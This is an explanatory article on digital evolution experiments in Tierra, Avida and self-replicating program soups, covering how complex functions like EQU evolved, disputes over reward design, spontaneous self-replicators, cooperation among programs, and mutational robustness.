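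A 2026 article on Adami's book in Science and Culture Today, which publishes arguments for intelligent design, argues that Tierra's programs evolved only by losing, duplicating or slightly changing code, even though the system had room for many other strategies. The article blames Darwinian evolution rather than a simple environment, because the networked version of Tierra also stalled. It says Avida succeeded because its designers guided it step by step. Adami reports that rewarding addition was not enough, and that he first had to reward programs for reading and writing numbers.

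The networked version counts against the idea that any richer environment is enough. It does not show that mutation and selection are insufficient in general, because its programs still had the fixed structure and limited interactions that Taylor criticises. Taylor also cites comparisons by Ray in which small changes to Tierra's instruction set led to very different results, so what mutation and selection produce must depend partly on the system's design.

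In Zaman and colleagues' experiment, harder functions earned no larger reward, yet some populations with parasites still evolved EQU, the hardest function. The pressure towards it came from other evolving programs, which answers part of the claim about guidance. The experimenters still chose the nine functions and designed the way parasites infected hosts, so human design still played a part.

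## How does Avida work, and how did complex functions evolve in it?

Each organism in Avida has its own virtual machine, which removes the main way Tierra's programs exploited one another. No organism could run on another's processor until Luis Zaman added parasites. Organisms can also gain processor time by performing calculations. In 2003, Lenski and colleagues used these rewards to record, mutation by mutation, how a complex function evolved from a program that could only copy itself.

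### Inside one cell of the grid

The populations in the 2003 experiment lived on a grid of 3,600 cells, with one organism per cell. Each organism has a virtual machine with three registers and two stacks that store 32-bit numbers. Its genome is a circular sequence of instructions drawn from a set of 26. The machine executes the genome's instructions in order unless it reaches a jump, which finds its target by matching a pattern of labels, as in Tierra.

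The ancestor was 50 instructions long. Fifteen of these did the copying, and the other 35 were identical no-operations, which did nothing but left room for new code to arise by mutation. The copying loop checked whether it had reached the end of the genome after each instruction it copied. The ancestor executed 189 instructions to produce one offspring.

Avida places each offspring at random in one of nine cells, either the parent's own or one of the eight around it, and any program already there dies. Avida has no reaper, but a program that copies itself slowly is more likely to lose its cell to a neighbour's offspring before it finishes.

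Each copied instruction had a 0.25% chance of turning into a different one, and each copied genome had a 5% chance of losing an instruction and a 5% chance of gaining one. The ancestor had 50 instructions, so it averaged 50 × 0.0025 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.225 mutations per copy, or about one for every four or five offspring. Occasionally a genome also divided unevenly, which deleted or duplicated a stretch of instructions.

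### Merit, gestation time and fitness

Two quantities determine how fast an organism reproduces. Merit is a number that sets its share of processor time. *Origin of life in a digital microcosm* (2017) describes it as determining how many instructions the organism can execute per update, where the average is about 30. Gestation time is the number of instructions the organism has to execute to make one copy. Then

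fitness = merit / gestation time

Lenski and colleagues calculated merit as genome length multiplied by the rewards the organism had earned. A longer genome takes longer to copy but also receives more processor time, so selection does not simply shrink genomes, unlike in some of Ray's runs.

Suppose a mutation lets the ancestor perform a calculation that doubles its merit, but the extra steps lengthen gestation by 10%, from 189 instructions to 208. The mutant's fitness is then higher by a factor of 2 / 1.1, or about 1.8. In a population of ancestors, each organism gets 30 instructions per update, so it divides every 6.3 updates. The mutant gets about 60 instructions per update in that population, so it divides about every 3.5 updates.

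This advantage lasts only while other organisms lack the mutation. Merit determines each organism's share of a fixed total of instructions, so once every organism has the mutation, each again executes 30 instructions per update. A copy then takes 6.9 updates, which is longer than before the mutation arose. Selection still maintains the calculation, because an organism that lost it would copy itself more slowly than the rest.

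A calculation that doubles merit raises fitness if it less than doubles gestation time. *Evolution of differentiated expression patterns in digital organisms* states the general rule that selection favours a new function if the gain in speed exceeds the time spent performing it. This rule leaves out how many of the copies work, so it can miss cases where slower but more robust types win.

### The nine rewarded operations

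Organisms can read 32-bit numbers from their environment and write numbers back. If an output matches the result of a rewarded logic operation in all 32 bits, Avida multiplies the organism's merit by a fixed amount. An organism can earn the reward for each operation only once in its life.

Organisms build all nine operations from nand, the language's only logic instruction, which gives 0 where both inputs are 1, and 1 everywhere else. The reward for an operation is 2^n, where n is the smallest number of nands needed to perform it.

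| Operation | The output is 1 where | NANDs needed | Merit multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOT | A is 0 | 1 | 2 |
| NAND | A and B are not both 1 | 1 | 2 |
| AND | A and B are both 1 | 2 | 4 |
| OR_N | A is 1 or B is 0 | 2 | 4 |
| OR | A or B is 1 | 3 | 8 |
| AND_N | A is 1 and B is 0 | 3 | 8 |
| NOR | A and B are both 0 | 4 | 16 |
| XOR | A and B differ | 4 | 16 |
| EQU | A and B are the same | 5 | 32 |

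To see how five NANDs make EQU, take the four-bit numbers A = 1100 and B = 1010, which agree in their first and last positions:

1. A NAND B = 0111
2. A NAND 0111 = 1011
3. B NAND 0111 = 1101
4. 1011 NAND 1101 = 0110, which is XOR
5. 0110 NAND 0110 = 1001, which is EQU

The organism also has to read both numbers, keep the intermediate results in the right registers and output the last one. The shortest program that Lenski and colleagues could write for EQU took 19 instructions, and it could not copy itself. Zimmer put the chance of random mutations alone producing that exact program at about one in a thousand trillion trillion. This is roughly one in 26^19, the number of possible sequences of 19 instructions. Many other programs also perform EQU, so the chance of producing any one of them is higher.

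### What evolved

The group started 50 populations, each with 3,600 copies of the ancestor, and ran them for 100,000 updates, or nearly 16,000 generations at the ancestor's replication rate. EQU evolved in 23 of the populations.

In another 50 populations, only EQU earned a reward, and none of them evolved it. These populations produced more genomes than the others, an average of 21.5 million compared with 12.2 million, because their genomes tended to be smaller and their generations shorter. Both numbers are tiny compared with the 5.6 × 10^70 possible genomes of 50 instructions, so the extra genomes made little difference without simpler functions to build on.

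The group then checked whether any particular simpler function was necessary for EQU to evolve. They removed the reward for each of the eight simpler operations and for each of the 28 possible pairs, which gave 36 environments, and evolved ten populations in each. Every environment had at least one population that evolved EQU, and 124 of the 360 populations did so overall (34%). The figure was 46% when all nine operations earned rewards, and chance could plausibly account for the difference.

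The routes to EQU also varied widely. The lineages took between 51 and 721 steps to reach it, counting only generations in which an offspring differed from its parent. Just before the last step, the parents could perform between four and eight of the eight simpler operations, and each operation was missing from at least one parent.

Ofria later repeated the experiment with a limited supply of numbers, so that the reward for an operation fell as more organisms used it. According to Zimmer, EQU evolved in every trial, in a fifth of the time. Ofria suspected that evolution had more starting points because several types of organism could now coexist. This explanation is consistent with the result, but Zimmer's article does not describe a test of it.

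### One lineage, step by step

Because Avida records every birth, Lenski and colleagues could trace the exact line of descent in one of the 23 successful populations. That line had 344 steps from the ancestor to the most common genome at the end, and EQU appeared at step 111. Of the first 111 steps, 45 raised fitness, 48 left it unchanged and 18 lowered it.

Most of the harmful mutations reduced fitness by about 3% or less, and these may have spread only because a useful mutation arose soon afterwards in the same genome. Two others cut fitness by more than half. One of these disrupted copying, and the next mutation in the lineage, in a distant part of the genome, repaired the damage.

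The other came at step 110 and destroyed the ability to perform NAND. Only two organisms ever had this genome, but one of them produced the offspring that performed EQU. To test whether EQU depended on the harmful mutation, the group reversed it in the first EQU organism, which then could no longer perform EQU.

Together, the two mutations raised the organism's merit fourfold, even though the first one lowered it. The first mutation removed NAND, which halved merit. The second produced EQU, which multiplied merit by 32, but also removed AND, which divided it by 4.

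To find out which instructions in the new genome EQU depended on, the group replaced each of the 60, one at a time, with an instruction that did nothing. Replacing any of 35 of them destroyed EQU, and 22 of those 35 were also necessary for simpler functions. Evolution had added 27 of the 35 since the ancestor, 26 of them before any organism in the lineage could perform EQU. The last mutation completed a set of instructions that earlier selection for other functions had built up.

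In five of the 23 populations that evolved EQU, the mutation just before the one that produced EQU had lowered fitness. Reversing that harmful mutation removed EQU in three of the five. Harmful mutations were therefore sometimes necessary, but most populations did not need one at that point.

### Did the rewards build in the result?

The experiment soon became part of the dispute over intelligent design, whose proponents argue that a system that fails when any part is missing could not have evolved gradually. *Evolving Complex Stuff* (The Panda's Thumb, 2004) presented the work as a growing problem for them. Creationists flooded the Avida team with emails, and many downloaded the software to look for a fatal flaw. According to Ofria, they found only a few minor glitches.

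A more serious criticism concerns the rewards rather than whether the software works. The experimenters rewarded simple operations, rewarded harder ones more, and chose operations that happened to be useful for building EQU. Science and Culture Today argues that with this step-by-step guidance, Avida no longer simulates evolution. It cites Adami's experience with addition, which evolved only after he had rewarded simpler abilities.

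Lenski and colleagues anticipated the objection that they had rigged the experiment by rewarding simpler functions. They replied that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediate stages, and that EQU failed to evolve without them in their own control. This is a good answer to the claim that a function with dozens of necessary parts can never evolve by mutation and selection, because the first EQU program had 35 such parts. The 36 altered environments also make it hard to argue that the rewards dictated a fixed sequence of steps, since no single operation or pair of operations had to be rewarded for EQU to evolve.

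The critics are right that the experimenters supplied the rewards for simpler functions that led to EQU. The experiment does not measure how often nature rewards such intermediate steps, or how close together those steps are. Removing the rewards for two of the eight simpler functions made little difference, and removing all eight stopped EQU from evolving. Lenski and colleagues did not test the range in between, so we don't know how few rewards are too few. The experiment does show that if simpler functions are useful and share parts with a complex one, random mutation and selection can produce the complex one by many different routes, without anyone specifying the steps.

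### How large does a reward have to be?

In *The effects of low-impact mutations in digital organisms*, Nelson and Sanford (2011) questioned the size of the rewards. They measured a reward by its fitness effect, the amount it adds to an organism's relative fitness. Doubling fitness is an effect of 1.0, and the reward for EQU is an effect of 31. They pointed out that biologists consider effects between 0.01 and 0.1 large.

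Nelson and Sanford gave all nine operations the same fitness effect and tested eight values from 0 to 1.0, with 20 populations at each. At 0.075 or less, no operations evolved. At about 0.2, half of the operations evolved. They also let populations evolve under Avida's normal rewards and then switched them to smaller rewards. At 0.075 or less, these populations lost every operation they had.

The simpler operations still arose easily. In 20 runs without rewards, an average of 6.4 of the nine operations appeared at some point, although XOR and EQU never did. Selection was too weak to spread or preserve those that appeared.

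Mutation probably accounts for a good part of this. Nelson and Sanford used a 100-instruction ancestor and an error rate of 0.75% per copied instruction, which gave 0.85 mutations per copy, nearly four times the 2003 figure. Suppose an operation depends on 12 instructions and any change to them breaks it. At their error rate, 0.9925^12, or about 91% of copies, keep the operation, so it has to raise fitness by more than 9% just to make up for the losses. At the 2003 error rate, 97% of copies keep it and a gain of about 3% is enough. (Both figures ignore insertions and deletions, which would raise them somewhat.)

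Nelson and Sanford's own results are consistent with this. When they lowered the mutation rate to 0.5 per copy, the average share of organisms performing an evolved operation rose from 84.5% to 90%. But they tested this rate only with the normal, large rewards, so they did not find out whether it would also lower the threshold of 0.075.

They counted an operation as having evolved only if at least half the population performed it at the end. If selection favoured an operation but mutation held it at 30%, it would have counted as a failure, so their description of such small effects as "entirely invisible to selection" is too strong.

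Nelson and Sanford anticipated the objection that Avida is unusually noisy. They argued that living things probably face more noise, because so many processes come between a gene and its effect on survival. They may be right, but they also accepted that the threshold would differ between systems, and they cited a study of *E. coli* in which it must have been far lower. In that study, a mutation that raised fitness by only about 1.4% took over the population within 2,000 generations. The 0.075 threshold therefore applies to Avida with particular settings and is not a general limit on evolution.

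Nelson and Sanford's criticism of the size of the rewards is stronger. Under normal settings, average fitness rose about 20-million-fold in 10,000 generations, whereas *E. coli* in a laboratory experiment improved by about 48% over the same number. When every operation had an effect of 1.0, fitness in Avida rose 180-fold. Their comparison of the 20-million-fold rise to a mammal's generation time shrinking from 30 years to 1.6 minutes is misleading, because merit only gives an organism a larger share of a fixed total of processor time. Gestation time in those runs fell from 389 instructions to an average of 310. Even so, the large rewards made it much easier for selection to preserve new operations, so the speed at which EQU evolved doesn't show how fast complex features evolve in nature.

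### What the rewards pay for

An organism's fitness depends on the ratio of its merit to its gestation time, so anything that raises this ratio can spread. *Is information a selectable trait?* (2014) describes the same two ways to grow faster: copying the genome more efficiently and making better use of the environment. Both sides in this dispute treat the rewards as the experimenters' instructions to the population, but the experimenters had only the second way in mind when they set them.

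The populations that could earn a reward only for EQU never performed it, but they still evolved towards smaller genomes and faster generations.

Selection acts on the product of the rewards for all tasks, so a mutation that destroys one task can still spread if it gains a larger reward for another. In 20 of the 23 populations that evolved EQU, the mutation that produced it destroyed at least one other operation the parent could perform. In one of Nelson and Sanford's runs, a mutation produced XOR, which multiplied the reward by 16, by disabling NOT and AND, which together multiplied it by 8. Organisms with the mutation took over, and NOT and AND nearly vanished, though NOT evolved again within about 100 generations.

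The rewards also don't control how an organism gets its answer, since Avida checks only the output. Adami examined organisms he had rewarded for adding numbers and found some of their methods obvious, but others made no sense to him at first. Organisms are just as free in how they pass any test an experimenter adds, and in one case they evolved to stop replicating while Ofria was testing them.

Some changes exploited the copying process. Lehman and colleagues describe Avida populations in which some genomes had stayed near the ancestral length of 50 instructions and others were about twice as long. In the longer ones, a mutation had put a second copy instruction into the copying loop, so the loop checked for the end of the genome only after copying two instructions. If the genome had an odd number of instructions, say 51, the loop copied the last instruction and then the first one again before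 it checked, so it missed the end and continued around the circular genome. On the second pass, the pairs were shifted by one instruction, so the check came right after the last instruction and copying stopped. The offspring had 102 instructions.

Avida's designers had not intended this way of doubling a genome. The researchers discovered it only because reviewers of a paper on sexual reproduction noticed that the populations fell into two distinct groups.

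## Can self-copying programs arise without being designed?

Runs of Tierra and Avida start from a hand-written self-replicator. Avida's designers wrote one because they assumed self-replicators were too rare for a random search to find. LaBar, Adami and Hintze (2015), in *Does self-replication imply evolvability?*, explain this reasoning using a standard ancestor of 15 instructions. A random sequence of that length has a 1 in 26^15 chance (about 1 in 1.7 × 10^21) of matching it exactly. A thousand processors, each testing a million sequences per second, would need about 50,000 years to find it. But this estimate covers only one sequence, and many others might also copy themselves.

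### Random searches

Cotler and colleagues note that John Koza found self-replicators by random search among Lisp programs. Andrew Pargellis of Bell Laboratories reported a similar result in 1996 with Amoeba, a system modelled on Tierra. According to a *New Scientist* article quoted in Tyler's *Modelling of abiogenesis* (1996), 700 of the 1,000 memory slots initially held random instructions and the other 300 were empty, and Pargellis said that artificial life forms emerged from this mixture. Greenbaum and Pargellis write in *Self-Replicators Emerge from a Self-Organizing Prebiotic Computer World* that Amoeba, unlike Tierra, lets programs overwrite one another.

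A later version of Amoeba used a language of 32 instructions, chosen so that a random program would need nine essential ones to copy itself. *Spontaneous Generation and Colony Formation in the Amoeba World* (2000) reports colonies whose members had only seven. Seven were enough because a processor could pass from one member to its neighbour. If each essential instruction has to be a particular one in a particular place, needing two fewer makes a working program 32 × 32 = 1,024 times more likely to arise by chance.

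In Avida, LaBar, Adami and Hintze tested a billion random sequences at each of three lengths. They found 6 self-replicators among the sequences of 8 instructions, 58 among those of 15 (about one in 17 million) and 106 among those of 30. Self-replicators are this common partly because most probably do not need every instruction in their genomes. How common they are also depends on the programming language, and Avida's had changed since 1993. *Origin of life in a digital microcosm* later tested all 209 billion sequences of 8 instructions and found 914 self-replicators. It also confirmed that no shorter sequence could copy itself.

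A program counted as a self-replicator if it produced offspring that could also reproduce, even if the copy was inexact. None of the programs with 15 or 30 instructions copied itself exactly, even with mutation switched off. The errors came from the programs' own code, so each parent always made the same errors. LaBar, Hintze and Adami (2015), in *Evolvability Tradeoffs in Emergent Digital Replicators*, searched the same billion 15-instruction sequences again but required offspring to be as long as their parents. They found 75 self-replicators, 22 of which made exact copies.

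All but about 3% of the original 170 at least doubled their fitness within 1,000 generations. When calculations earned rewards, each of the 58 programs with 15 instructions evolved at least one calculation in at least one of its ten populations. The hand-written ancestor did worse than any of them, as only one of its ten populations evolved any calculations.

The ancestor was already a good copier, and *Evolvability Tradeoffs* found signs of a more general trade-off. Of its 75 self-replicators, 62 set up the copy in the same way, and most of these ran through their whole genome repeatedly to copy it. Another 12 had a short copying loop at the start, and one combined both methods. The group that improved its copying more evolved fewer new calculations. LaBar and colleagues attribute this difference to how each group copies itself, so the first self-replicator to appear can affect what its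 descendants are likely to evolve.

### The program soup of 2024

These searches tested random programs one at a time. In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues instead let random programs rewrite one another. Their main language, BFF, is a version of Brainfuck, a language with very few commands. BFF programs can move two heads along a tape of bytes, change the byte under a head, copy a byte from one head's position to the other's, and repeat a section of code. Most of the 256 possible byte values do nothing. Code and data share a tape, so a program can change itself as it runs.

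The experiment works as follows:

1. Fill a soup with 131,072 tapes, each with 64 random bytes.
2. Pick two tapes at random and join them into one tape of 128 bytes.
3. Run the joined tape as a single program, with a limit on the number of steps.
4. Cut it in half again and return both halves to the soup, including any changes.

Nothing in this procedure scores the tapes or copies them. But if the code on the first tape happens to write all its bytes over the second, two copies go back into the soup, and each can then do the same to other tapes.

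The researchers detected a takeover by compressing the soup, because random bytes hardly compress, while a soup full of copies shrinks to a small fraction of its size. Their measure, high-order entropy, is the Shannon entropy, which depends only on how often each byte value occurs, minus the compressed size per byte. It is close to zero for random tapes and jumps when copies of one program fill the soup. The researchers also gave every byte a unique tag, which programs copied along with the byte. During a takeover, the number of different tags falls sharply because most bytes descend from a few originals.

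Self-replicators took over in 40% of 1,000 runs within 16,000 epochs, or rounds of pairing. Takeovers also happened without random mutation, and the researchers attributed them mainly to programs modifying themselves and each other. No self-replicators arose in the soup when programs were written in SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, although one can be written in it by hand.

### Finding a self-replicator and spreading it

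Compression reveals a takeover, but a self-replicator may appear long before one or die out without spreading. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), a Google team that includes some of the 2024 researchers, therefore built a test for individual programs in *BFF*. They put the program in the front half of nine tapes, fill the back half of each with random bytes, and run them. They then move each back half to the front, add new random bytes behind it, and run the tape again, for five runs in all. A self-replicator should survive this because it writes a new copy of itself into the back half on each run.

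At the end, the researchers count the positions where at least three of the nine front halves still match the original program, and check how well the back halves agree with one another. A program passes if it scores at least 48 out of 64 on both measures. They do not require a perfect score because some self-replicators don't copy their unused bytes. The threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but any value above about 20 gives similar results.

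With this test, the group could compare the soup with simpler ways of producing programs.

| Source of the programs | Average number tested before the first self-replicator |
|---|---|
| Tapes interacting in the soup | 5,000,000 |
| Random tapes, all byte values equally likely | 29,000,000 |
| Random tapes, with the byte frequencies that the soup writes shortly before a takeover | 1,700,000 |
| Random tapes, about half instructions | 450,000 |
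| The same, with the value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

The soup needed an average of 2.5 million interactions to produce a self-copying program. Each interaction can change both tapes, so it gives two programs to test, for a total of 5 million programs. Random tapes took about six times as many when every byte value was equally likely, but far fewer than the soup when the bytes came from a better mixture. The byte value 64 helps because it can set the two heads exactly one tape apart, which lets a program copy itself to the right place without first lining up the heads.

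Knierim and colleagues describe the best mixture as roughly 25 times more efficient than the soup. That figure appears to come from comparing 94,000 programs with 2.5 million interactions. The table counts programs tested in both cases, which gives a ratio of about 53.

The comparison could still be unfair, because a new random tape replaces every byte, while an interaction in the soup changes only about 1% to 2% of them before a takeover. The group therefore also tried a random walk, in which each byte had a small fixed chance of changing at every step. With a 1% chance and the best mixture of byte values, the walk found a self-replicator after testing 990,000 programs, about a fifth of the soup's total. With all byte values equally likely, it tested 440 million, 88 times the soup's total.

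Self-replicators arise in the soup much faster than under blind mutation at a similar rate, but more slowly than under mutation that favours useful bytes. Some of the soup's advantage over blind search probably comes from the bytes its programs write, since random tapes with those byte frequencies also did well. Knierim and colleagues are right that interaction is not an unusually powerful way to search. But their faster method requires someone to know which bytes are instructions, even if using that knowledge takes only a coin flip for each byte.

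Self-replicators can take over only if tapes interact. A self-replicator can arise whenever the right bytes come together on one tape, however they got there, but to spread, it has to run beside another tape that it can write to. A process that mutates each tape separately may produce many self-replicators, but they never replace their neighbours.

The group also tested whether self-replicators can arise only by joining pieces that programs have already copied. They limited how far such joins could build on one another and cancelled any interaction that exceeded the limit. Self-replicators still appeared, only somewhat later under a limit of two, but they could not take over. Someone measuring only compression would have missed them and might have concluded that the limit had stopped self-replication from arising. Even when the group banned copying, so that programs could change bytes only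 by adding or subtracting, a self-replicator appeared within 50 million epochs in 40% of runs.

This may also explain part of the wait in the 2024 runs. In a soup of 131,072 tapes, 2.5 million interactions take about 38 epochs, yet most of those runs had no takeover after 16,000 epochs. The comparison is rough because the 2026 experiments mainly used a version of BFF with a different copying instruction. Still, it suggests that a self-replicator's first appearance may be a poor predictor of when, or whether, one will spread.

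### Copying and calculating in 32 bytes

Once self-replicators have taken over, they can crowd out other abilities. This happened in an experiment by Cicala and colleagues that used programs in the machine code of the Z80, a real microprocessor. The researchers divided the soup into 32 niches, each a grid of 128 by 128 programs with its own polynomial. Eighteen of the polynomials were linear, ten quadratic and four cubic. Programs that could evaluate their niche's polynomial got more chances to interact, and faster programs got a larger increase. A program usually interacted with a neighbour, but 5% of the time its partner could come from any niche.

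The first self-replicators to take over used their whole program for copying. They consisted of pairs of instructions: a load, which puts two bytes into a register, and a push, which writes them to the partner's memory. They had no loop, so they needed a long chain of these pairs. They displaced programs that could solve polynomials but could not copy themselves.

The compact self-replicators that replaced them used LDIR, a Z80 instruction that copies a whole block of memory. The shortest version the researchers tested needed four bytes, two to set the destination and two for LDIR. The short code also made the program more robust, since a mutation to a random byte changes one of those four only one time in eight.

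When the group removed the polynomial test, the compact self-replicators still took over, but more slowly. A shortage of interactions cannot explain the delay, because without the test every program interacted whenever it had a partner. The group then disabled LDIR and two related instructions, and a different compact self-replicator evolved. It copied one byte at a time in a loop and needed 11 bytes in the researchers' version. It took over much more slowly, and only the populations with a polynomial test consistently completed the takeover. Without the test, the takeover was still incomplete after ten million epochs.

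Movement between niches made it possible to solve the harder polynomials. Isolated niches solved only linear ones, but too much mixing also hurt performance on the harder tasks. The group then ran each polynomial separately, with a population as large as all 32 niches combined. These large populations solved at most 15 of the 32 polynomials, all among the simplest. Giving partial credit for nearly correct answers did not help. As with EQU in Avida, solutions to simpler problems provided material for harder ones, although here the material came from programs in other niches.

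In another control, whenever two programs interacted, the system replaced one with an exact copy of the other, so programs could use all 32 bytes for arithmetic. The group ran each version 2,000 times and counted a polynomial as solved if at least 10% of the programs in its niche gave the right answer for all 16 possible inputs.

| Polynomials | Runs that solved them when programs copied themselves | Runs that solved them with built-in copying |
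|---|---|---|
| Linear | Large majority | Large majority |
| Quadratic | About 50–60% | Over 96% on average |
| Cubic | 3.8–7.0% | 21.0–30.8% |

Self-copying is therefore a handicap if the only goal is to solve the polynomials, because it takes up space in the program and a mutation can break it. With self-copying, solutions to the same polynomial did descend from a wider range of niches. This difference remained when the group raised the mutation rate in the control, so more frequent random changes don't explain it. But the extra variety did not lead to more solutions within a million epochs.

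### When do self-replicators stop stealing?

Programs that arise in a soup spread by overwriting their neighbours, so they seem unlikely to cooperate. In *Tapes Together Strong*, Jha, Cicala and colleagues (2026) studied whether such programs would at least stop taking one another's energy. The researchers filled a soup with 16,384 random 32-byte Z80 programs and gave each one 24 units of energy per epoch. Programs could store up to 255 units, and each instruction used one.

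The two programs in a pair ran at the same time, each on its own processor. The chance that a program executed the next instruction equaled its share of the pair's energy. For example, a program with 30 units had a 75% chance if its partner had 10.

The researchers added an instruction, STEAL, that took energy from a program's partner but delivered only 80% of it to the program that stole. Suppose a program needs 11 instructions to copy itself, and each theft takes 16 units. If neither program steals, each gains 24 − 11 = 13 units. If only one steals, it gains 25.8 and the other loses 3. If both steal, each gains 9.8. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because a program gains more by stealing regardless of what its partner does, but both gain less if both steal than if neither does.

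Jha and colleagues use "cooperative" narrowly, to describe a program that copies itself without executing STEAL. Such a program may still overwrite its partner.

Self-replicators evolved from random bytes, and stealing stayed low even when partners met at random and had no memory of each other. According to Jha and colleagues, theft wastes energy that the thief also depends on. A pair that runs short of energy executes fewer instructions, so the thief may fail to finish copying itself. Programs that do not steal can build up reserves over several epochs and run faster than their next partner. In one recorded interaction, such a program stopped a thief partway through its code and overwrote it.

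Waste alone does not explain the result. If it were the main reason, more efficient theft should have produced more thieves, but the average proportion of thieves stayed between about 17% and 21% when the group varied the share of stolen energy that reached the thief from 25% to 95%. Varying the amount stolen made a larger difference, with averages from 7.5% to 31%, but the proportion did not rise or fall steadily as the amount increased.

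To look for another cause, Jha and colleagues built a simpler model in which each program either always stole or never did, and changed only the order of events. Thieves took over when energy after the encounter determined which program reproduced, because they could use their gains immediately, but cooperators took over when reproduction depended on energy before the encounter. The researchers then let programs inherit the order of events as well as their behaviour. Cooperators won when mutual theft reduced total energy or left it unchanged, and they kept a substantial share of the population even when mutual theft increased it.

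The model makes it plausible that cooperation depends on when copying happens, but it does not show that the Z80 programs cooperated for this reason. In another of the group's experiments, however, stealing spread through a large part of the population. There, the program with more energy always ran first, programs could share energy as well as steal it, and each theft took 16 units. Whether programs stop stealing therefore depends on details of the environment that might seem minor.

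When some places received more energy than others, populations whose members interacted with random partners remained simple and low in energy. Populations whose members interacted only with neighbours did much better, because efficient self-replicators could develop in the richer areas and then spread into poorer ones.

Finally, Jha and colleagues gave programs extra energy for doing arithmetic. A program could work alone by adding a constant to its own input, or solve a joint problem by adding its partner's input to its own. If both solved the joint problem, each got 20% more than if both worked alone. But if one worked alone while the other solved the joint problem, the first got the most and the second got the least. The programs mostly evolved to solve the joint problem, especially when they interacted with neighbours. They solved fewer problems of both kinds when free energy was plentiful.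 When programs could no longer read their partners' inputs directly and each pair had to evolve a way to pass them on, success at the joint problem fell sharply and more programs worked alone.

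## Why does selection favour traits that nobody rewarded?

Because the compact Z80 programs in Cicala and colleagues' experiment needed only four bytes to copy themselves, few random changes could break them. The researchers had rewarded arithmetic but not robustness. However, an inherited trait tends to spread if it helps a program leave more working copies, whether or not anyone rewards it. Such traits include copying speed, genome length, the rate of copying errors and the damage those errors do.

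The way a program earns a reward affects how fast it can copy itself. Avida originally gave its programs 16-bit numbers. According to Ofria and Wilke, programs soon evolved to guess answers at random, because guessing often took less time than calculating. The designers switched to 32-bit numbers, which made lucky guesses much rarer.

### Slow copiers that beat fast ones

A genome's mutational robustness is the share of its possible mutations that leave it working as well as before. *Evolution of mutational robustness* (Wilke and Adami, 2003) explains why it matters with two programs that copy themselves equally fast. Half of each program's offspring carry a mutation. One mutation in ten is harmless in program A and one in five in program B, and the rest are lethal. So 55% of A's offspring survive and 60% of B's, and B's descendants multiply about 9% faster. If almost every offspring carried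 a mutation, B's descendants would multiply about twice as fast as A's.

In 2001, a group led by Claus Wilke used Avida to test whether robustness could also make up for slower copying. As Ofria and Wilke describe, the group took 40 strains that had already evolved and let each one evolve for another 1,000 generations in two separate populations, one with four times the mutation rate of the other. In most of the 40 pairs, the strain that evolved at the higher mutation rate copied itself more slowly than its partner.

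The group then picked the 12 pairs with the largest differences in speed. Without mutations, the faster strain in each pair copied itself at least 50% faster than the slower one, and in two pairs it was more than ten times faster. The strains in each pair competed directly at a range of mutation rates. In all 12 pairs, the faster strain won at low rates, but the slower one drove it extinct at high rates. In one pair, the advantage switched at about 1.25 mutations per copy.

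The group called this "survival of the flattest". The name comes from picturing genomes on a landscape, where height is copying speed and neighbouring genomes differ by one mutation. The fast strain sits on a tall, narrow peak, so most mutations make its offspring copy themselves much more slowly. The slow strain sits on a low, broad peak, so most of its offspring copy themselves about as fast as their parent.

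A simple model shows where the switch happens. Let w be a type's copying speed, U the average number of mutations per copy, and v the share of mutations that are harmless. If all other mutations are lethal, the type's effective growth rate is

w × e^(−U(1 − v))

Suppose a fast, fragile type has w = 2 and v = 0.2, and a slow, robust type has w = 1.5 and v = 0.7.

| Mutations per copy | Growth of the fast type | Growth of the slow type |
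|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.85 | 1.46 |
| 0.58 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.11 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.82 |

The two types grow equally fast when U = ln(2 / 1.5) / (0.7 − 0.2), or about 0.58. Above that rate, the slow type wins. If one type copies itself ten times faster than the other, the threshold is ln 10 divided by the difference in v. That difference can't exceed 1, so the slower type can win only if there are at least 2.3 mutations per copy. Real mutations often slow a program down without killing it, so these figures are only a rough guide to what happens in Avida.

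In this model, both types are already common. A new robust mutant, however, starts as a single slow program among many faster ones. Wilke and Adami report that it can still take over if its descendants would outgrow the established strain, and that its own copying speed has only a minor effect on its chances. Their evidence comes from mathematics and simulated RNA molecules.

### How genomes become robust

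Ofria and colleagues measured robustness by testing every possible single mutation of the most common genome in a population. They evolved 100 populations at each of three mutation rates, with genomes of fixed length. Populations with higher mutation rates had more robust genomes. But at all three rates, robustness slowly declined as the populations evolved rewarded calculations, because instructions that had been spare now did something useful.

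Edlund and Adami found in *Evolution of robustness in digital organisms* that at a high mutation rate, the share of mutations that were harmless often rose to as much as 30%. The effect of one mutation also came to depend less on whether another had already occurred, which they interpret as a loosening of the links between essential parts of the genome. Fixed-length genomes also became more robust, so robustness can increase without adding spare code. Wilke and Adami mention redundancy and the loss of highly optimised functions as possible causes, but acknowledge that they don't understand well what makes a digital genome robust.

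### The longest genome that selection can maintain

Copying errors also limit how long a genome can be. Suppose the best type in a soup makes s copies for every one that its competitors make. Its genome has L instructions, each comes out wrong with probability u, and any error turns the copy into an ordinary competitor. The best type can persist only if s × e^(−uL) is greater than 1, which means that

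L < ln(s) / u

Biologists call this limit on genome length the error threshold. If the best type copies itself twice as fast as the rest and the error rate is 0.001 per instruction, the limit is 693 instructions. With a longer genome, the best type would lose more copies to mutation than its faster copying could replace. Halving the error rate doubles the limit, while each doubling of the type's advantage adds 693 instructions at the original error rate. Robustness also raises the limit, because harmless mutations don't count. If half of all mutations are harmless, the limit rises from 693 to 1,386 instructions.

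The same calculation works for a single function if L is the number of instructions the function depends on. This may partly explain why Nelson and Sanford's populations lost every operation when the rewards were small.

A population that crosses the error threshold loses its best type but doesn't necessarily die out, because slower mutants may still be able to copy themselves. It dies out only when every type produces too few working copies, as in Tierra at Ray's highest mutation rates. Ofria and Wilke warn that a population in Avida can remain on the grid after losing all ability to reproduce, because Avida has no reaper.

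### When mutation rates can evolve

In these experiments, the researchers set the mutation rate. If organisms can inherit different mutation rates, selection can also reduce the damage by making mutations rarer. In *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation*, Clune, Misevic and colleagues (2008) studied how this affects a population's ability to adapt.

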